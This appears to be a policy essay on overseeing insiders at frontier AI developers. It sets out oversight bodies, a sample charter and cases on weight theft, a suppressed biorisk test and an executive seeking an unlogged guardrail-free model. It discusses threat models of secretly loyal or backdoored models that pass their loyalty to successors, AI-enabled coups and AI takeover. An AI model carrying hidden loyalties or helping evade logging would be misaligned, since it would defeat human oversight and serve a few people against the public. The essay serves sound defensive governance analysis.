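Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that commercial companies can't defend themselves against a determined foreign state. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. For the most dangerous ones, he wants government-audited data centres, federally vetted and cleared staff, continuous security training, and programmes to detect insider threats. He presents the cost as a joint investment in which the government helps pay for protection the country needs. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise treat the security of these companies as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

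This argument is good on theft but weaker on concealment, because a clearance system reduces the number of people who may know about a dangerous result and makes it a crime for them to tell anyone else. Arnold has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does, but his proposal says little about who would supervise the officials.

The second argument for public oversight concerns information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that when a company uses a model only internally, outsiders learn about it only if the company decides to tell them. A public body with a legal right of entry could inspect the company without its permission. For the same reason, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes independent oversight bodies that can issue subpoenas.

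*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how such a body might work from day to day. The framework would place independent examiners inside AI developers, following the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. The Pentagon already does something similar by stationing Defense Contract Management Agency staff in weapons manufacturers' plants to watch the work as it happens. Under the framework, the government would publish a scale of hazards within six months to give the examiners a common standard.

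Public oversight could come from a civilian agency rather than intelligence agencies. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". That would reduce the secrecy, but a president who could dismiss the agency's head would still strongly influence which company it investigated first.

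### Why executives are the hardest insiders to supervise

An engineer who opens the model weights at midnight looks suspicious because engineers' duties are narrow, but a chief executive has a plausible reason to ask for almost anything, and the people who might question him depend on him for their jobs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why AI could make this problem much worse.

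Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Leaders who want to do something illegal have always needed other people's help, such as soldiers for a coup or accountants for a fraud. Any of these people can refuse, stall or tell someone. Their paper identifies three ways AI could weaken this protection.

1. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that obey him, so that fewer people would be in a position to refuse.
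2. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person while it appears to serve its owner or the public. If that model then helped to build later models, it could pass on the same loyalty.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

The head of a leading developer is well placed to do all three. The arithmetic used earlier for leaks shows how much the number of witnesses matters. If each person working on an improper project independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 100 people does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. With five people, it is only about 23%. Real employees influence one another, so the figures would differ, but a project that needs fewer people will usually be easier to hide.

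Developers already use AI for much of their research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that AI agents do 5.7 workdays of work per human researcher each day. If each researcher works one day, the agents do about 85% of the total hours, though not necessarily 85% of the useful work. The paper also warns that companies may keep handing over research to AI until no human directs, reviews or authorises it. By then, hardly any engineers would be left to notice a strange instruction from the company's leaders.

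Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers test models for hidden loyalties and protect versions without guardrails from unauthorised use. They also want developers to tell outsiders how they use their computing power, and to share strong capabilities with several independent groups. An insider oversight body could help with the first two by recording who ordered each change to a model's training and who can use versions without guardrails.

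There are good objections to the argument. Nobody has seized a country this way, so the evidence is mostly reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. Courts, armies and rival developers would probably resist, and a lead of a few months might not be enough to overcome them. Sharing strong capabilities more widely would also give more people a chance to steal or misuse them.

Readers of *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum post about the paper, argued over how people seizing power would affect the chance that AI systems take over by themselves. One commenter thought an attempted coup would make it very easy for untrustworthy AI systems to take over, because the plotters would have to rely on their AI and couldn't easily use people to control it.

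An oversight body can refuse an executive private access before settling any of this, because the models developers have now could already be abused without a political plot. Someone could use a single account to spy on a journalist or read a competitor's email.

### A government project with its own safety board

If private executives are so hard to control, one response is to take the most powerful AI away from them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would happen if the US government combined work on such AI into one project under its control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. The paper explores how the government could do this more safely, without taking a position on whether it should.

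Her main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would bind the project. Congress would give it authority by statute, and its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site. The board would have to approve each larger training run and each new internal use of a model. Reversible decisions would need a simple majority, but starting to use a new model or resuming work after a pause would need a supermajority.

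Hastings-Woodhouse models the oversight board's composition on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees America's nuclear weapons plants. The safety board has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. The president nominates them from people with proven expertise, and the Senate confirms them. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. The Department of Energy must respond to the safety board's recommendations but may reject them, so she uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the model for binding power.

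Her proposal would also let any technical employee who feared an imminent danger stop a training run through a single contact person. The employee would then have to justify the halt. More senior people would approve each extension, and the board would make the final decision. For less urgent disagreements, three experts from outside the employee's chain of command would review the case. The employee would remain anonymous, could speak through a representative, and could appeal.

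A saboteur could stop the work and call it a safety concern. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. Alternatively, staff could be allowed only to request a pause, which would be safer against sabotage but might be too slow in a real emergency. She accepts that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for much more advanced models, so her rules would probably delay the project.

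Choosing the experts would also be difficult. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew them tended to be more worried. She would therefore choose members who understand these risks. That is sensible, but it could fill the board with people who agree with one another and give a president who disliked their views an easy reason to replace them.

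A bigger gap is in oversight of the people at the top. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety, so that it doesn't decide how the country uses AI against its rivals. She doesn't cover the concentration of power in her report, though she asks the project to plan for an attempted coup by insiders. A president who wanted the model for private political purposes could call the request strategic, and the board might then have no say. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid a single project unless they need it to reduce other risks.

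### An illustrative charter

The illustrative charter below borrows from the nuclear boards and the procedures described in earlier sections. No company or legislature has adopted it, and its numbers are suggestions.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Members | Five people, full time, for one five-year term each. One seat falls vacant every year, and a member stays until the successor arrives |
| Skills | One specialist each in AI testing, computer security, biology, employment law and investigations |
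| Conflicts of interest | No shares in any AI developer, and no work for the company under review in the past three years |
| Appointment | The appointing authority chooses from three names that a scientific academy puts forward |
| Staff | Twelve people, half of them engineers, whom the body hires itself from a budget fixed five years ahead |
| Records | A live copy of the access logs on the body's own machines, and any other record within 24 hours |
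| Suspension | Any member can suspend anyone's access. A second member must confirm this within 72 hours, and a hearing follows within 14 days, on full pay |
| Decision | The head of security decides ordinary cases. Three members who took no part in the suspension decide cases about executives |
| Appeal | From the head of security to three uninvolved members; from the members to a retired judge named in advance. Each appeal takes at most 21 days |
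| Corrections | If the company leaves a false safety claim uncorrected for seven days, the body may publish its own finding without the dangerous details |
| Yearly public report | Numbers of people in each access tier, suspensions, appeals and complaints, and a note of anything left out |

Five full-time members can do as much as a larger part-time committee. One would suspend, one would confirm and three would decide, which leaves nobody spare, so the charter would also need two substitutes to cover illness and conflicts of interest.

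Because the terms are short, a seat opens every year, and one person who made all the appointments would choose a majority within three years. Ten-year terms, with a seat opening every two years, would limit a president serving four years to two appointments, but a member's technical knowledge might be badly out of date by the end of the term. The academy's list is a compromise, and it works only if the academy is independent.

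A suspension under this charter would cover weights, safeguard-free models and dangerous test results. The body could not dismiss anyone or run the company.

### An engineer suspected of copying weights

Late on a Friday evening, the monitoring system detects that an engineer's account has sent 30 gigabytes out of the isolated network that holds a model's weights, as it did on each of the previous four nights. The model takes up two terabytes, so copying all of it at that rate would take about 67 nights. The engineer may be stealing the weights slowly, or moving test files that somebody forgot to register.

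1. Within minutes, a security analyst suspends his access to the weights. The system alerts the body's duty engineer at the same moment.
2. By Saturday morning, the body's staff have compared the company's log with their own copy, in case an administrator has altered it.
3. Within 24 hours, the head of security decides whether to call the FBI and tells the body's chair.
4. By Monday evening, a member of the body confirms the suspension or lifts it.
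5. Within 14 days, unless the police ask for a delay, the head of security hears the engineer's explanation and decides whether to remove his access permanently. If he appeals, three members rule within another 21 days.

A company board would handle most of this well, because it wants to catch a thief, but it could fail at the third step. If the company were about to sell shares, directors might prefer to call the matter a technical fault and let the engineer resign quietly. He could then take the files to his next job.

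An industry association's investigators might include people on loan from competitors, who would learn how the company guards its weights. If the engineer had been talking to another member company about a job, the association would also have to investigate that company, which helps fund it.

A government agency could quickly find out whether the engineer had contacts with a foreign intelligence service, but its involvement might complicate a trial. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using statements that police officers had made under threat of losing their jobs. If an official told the engineer to explain himself or lose his access, his lawyers could argue that the same rule protected his answer. An agency might also rely on secret intelligence he could never see or challenge.

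A body reporting to a legislature could check the logs, but under American law it probably couldn't order the suspension itself. Unless a contract gave it that power, it would have to ask the company to act, and it might not reach anyone on a Friday night.

### A former evaluator with a suppressed result

An evaluator leaves a company in March. In June the company releases a new model, and its risk report describes the model's help with biological weapons as negligible. She remembers an early test in which the model gave substantial help with several difficult steps. She has no copies, and she wants to tell a newspaper.

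Her contract allows her to tell the oversight body everything she knows. The body acknowledges her report within two days and speeds up the usual inquiry because the model is already on sale. By the fifth day, its biologist has found the original test in the company's records. Management then has seven days to explain in writing why the risk report left the test out.

Suppose management replies that a later test found almost no help. The biologist finds that this test used the public version of the model, so it doesn't show what a person with a safeguard-free copy could do. By the sixteenth day, three members with no connection to the case decide that the risk report is misleading and tell the company to correct it. If the company refuses, the body publishes a correction on the twenty-third day.

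The body also tells the evaluator in writing what she may now say. She can tell the newspaper that the company found the model gave substantial help and left this out of the report, but she can't describe the questions that produced the help. If the later test had used the same model and better questions, the members might have sided with management, and they would have given her their reasons.

This case would be difficult for a company board, particularly if the directors had approved the risk report. Admitting the error could expose them to lawsuits from investors. An outside director might press for a correction anyway, but the company's lawyers would probably advise her to say as little as possible.

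An industry association would have conflicting motives, neither related to whether the test was sound. Its members might protect the company to keep the public from asking about their own reports, but they might also enjoy seeing a competitor in trouble.

A government agency could fail if the administration wanted the model to succeed, perhaps because the armed forces were already using it. If the company had run the test under a government contract, officials could classify the result, and the evaluator could go to prison for disclosing it. An administration hostile to the company might instead leak the most alarming details.

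A body that answers to a legislature would do best in this case, because its main power is to report what it finds. But a politician might want to see the test questions as well as the conclusion, and a member who obtained them could read them aloud in Congress, as Senator Gravel did with the Pentagon Papers. The body should therefore give the legislature only its finding and keep the questions on its own machines.

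### A chief executive who wants a private model

A chief executive asks an administrator to put a model without safeguards on a private machine with logging turned off. He says he needs it to prepare for a confidential negotiation. Nobody has accused him of anything, and he may be telling the truth.

Under the charter, the administrator can't approve the request, because the body decides on access for executives. She forwards it within an hour. By Tuesday evening, a member of the body offers him the ordinary model instead. To protect his negotiation, the body will store an encrypted record that nobody opens unless a specific concern arises. If he insists on a model without safeguards, he must say which task the ordinary one refused.

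Suppose he rejects the offer and pressures the administrator into setting up the machine on Wednesday. The body might easily miss it, because a single copy of a large model could run on about 30 chips. In a company with 100,000 chips, that is 0.03% of the total, far too little to stand out in the records of computing power. The body learns of it only because the administrator reports it that night.

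A member suspends the chief executive's access immediately, and one of the body's engineers goes with the security team to disconnect the machine and preserve its contents. A second member confirms the suspension by Saturday. The chief executive keeps his email and can still run the company. The body tells the independent directors on Thursday, since they decide whether he keeps his job. Three members hear his side within 14 days, and he can appeal to the retired judge.

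If the chief executive had helped choose the board's members, the board would be the weakest choice for the body to answer to in this case. Even honest directors might hesitate to confront an executive whom staff and investors supported, given what happened at OpenAI in 2023. If the body answered to an industry association, he could withdraw the company's membership, and the other chief executives on the association's council might want the same privilege for themselves.

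Government control could fail in two opposite ways. An agency whose head the president could dismiss might decide not to investigate an insider who was using the model to help the president's campaign, or might treat an ordinary test as a plot if the insider had criticised the president. A body that answered to the legislature would be harder for the president or the insider to influence, but if it could only write reports, the insider might keep the model for months before anyone took it away.

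The best arrangement for this case therefore combines a contract and a statute. The chief executive and the company sign a contract that lets the body suspend his access within hours. The statute protects the body's members and budget, and lets them report to a legislature if he ignores them. This still depends on the administrator telling the body about the machine. If the chief executive had asked an AI agent to set it up instead, there might have been nobody to report it.
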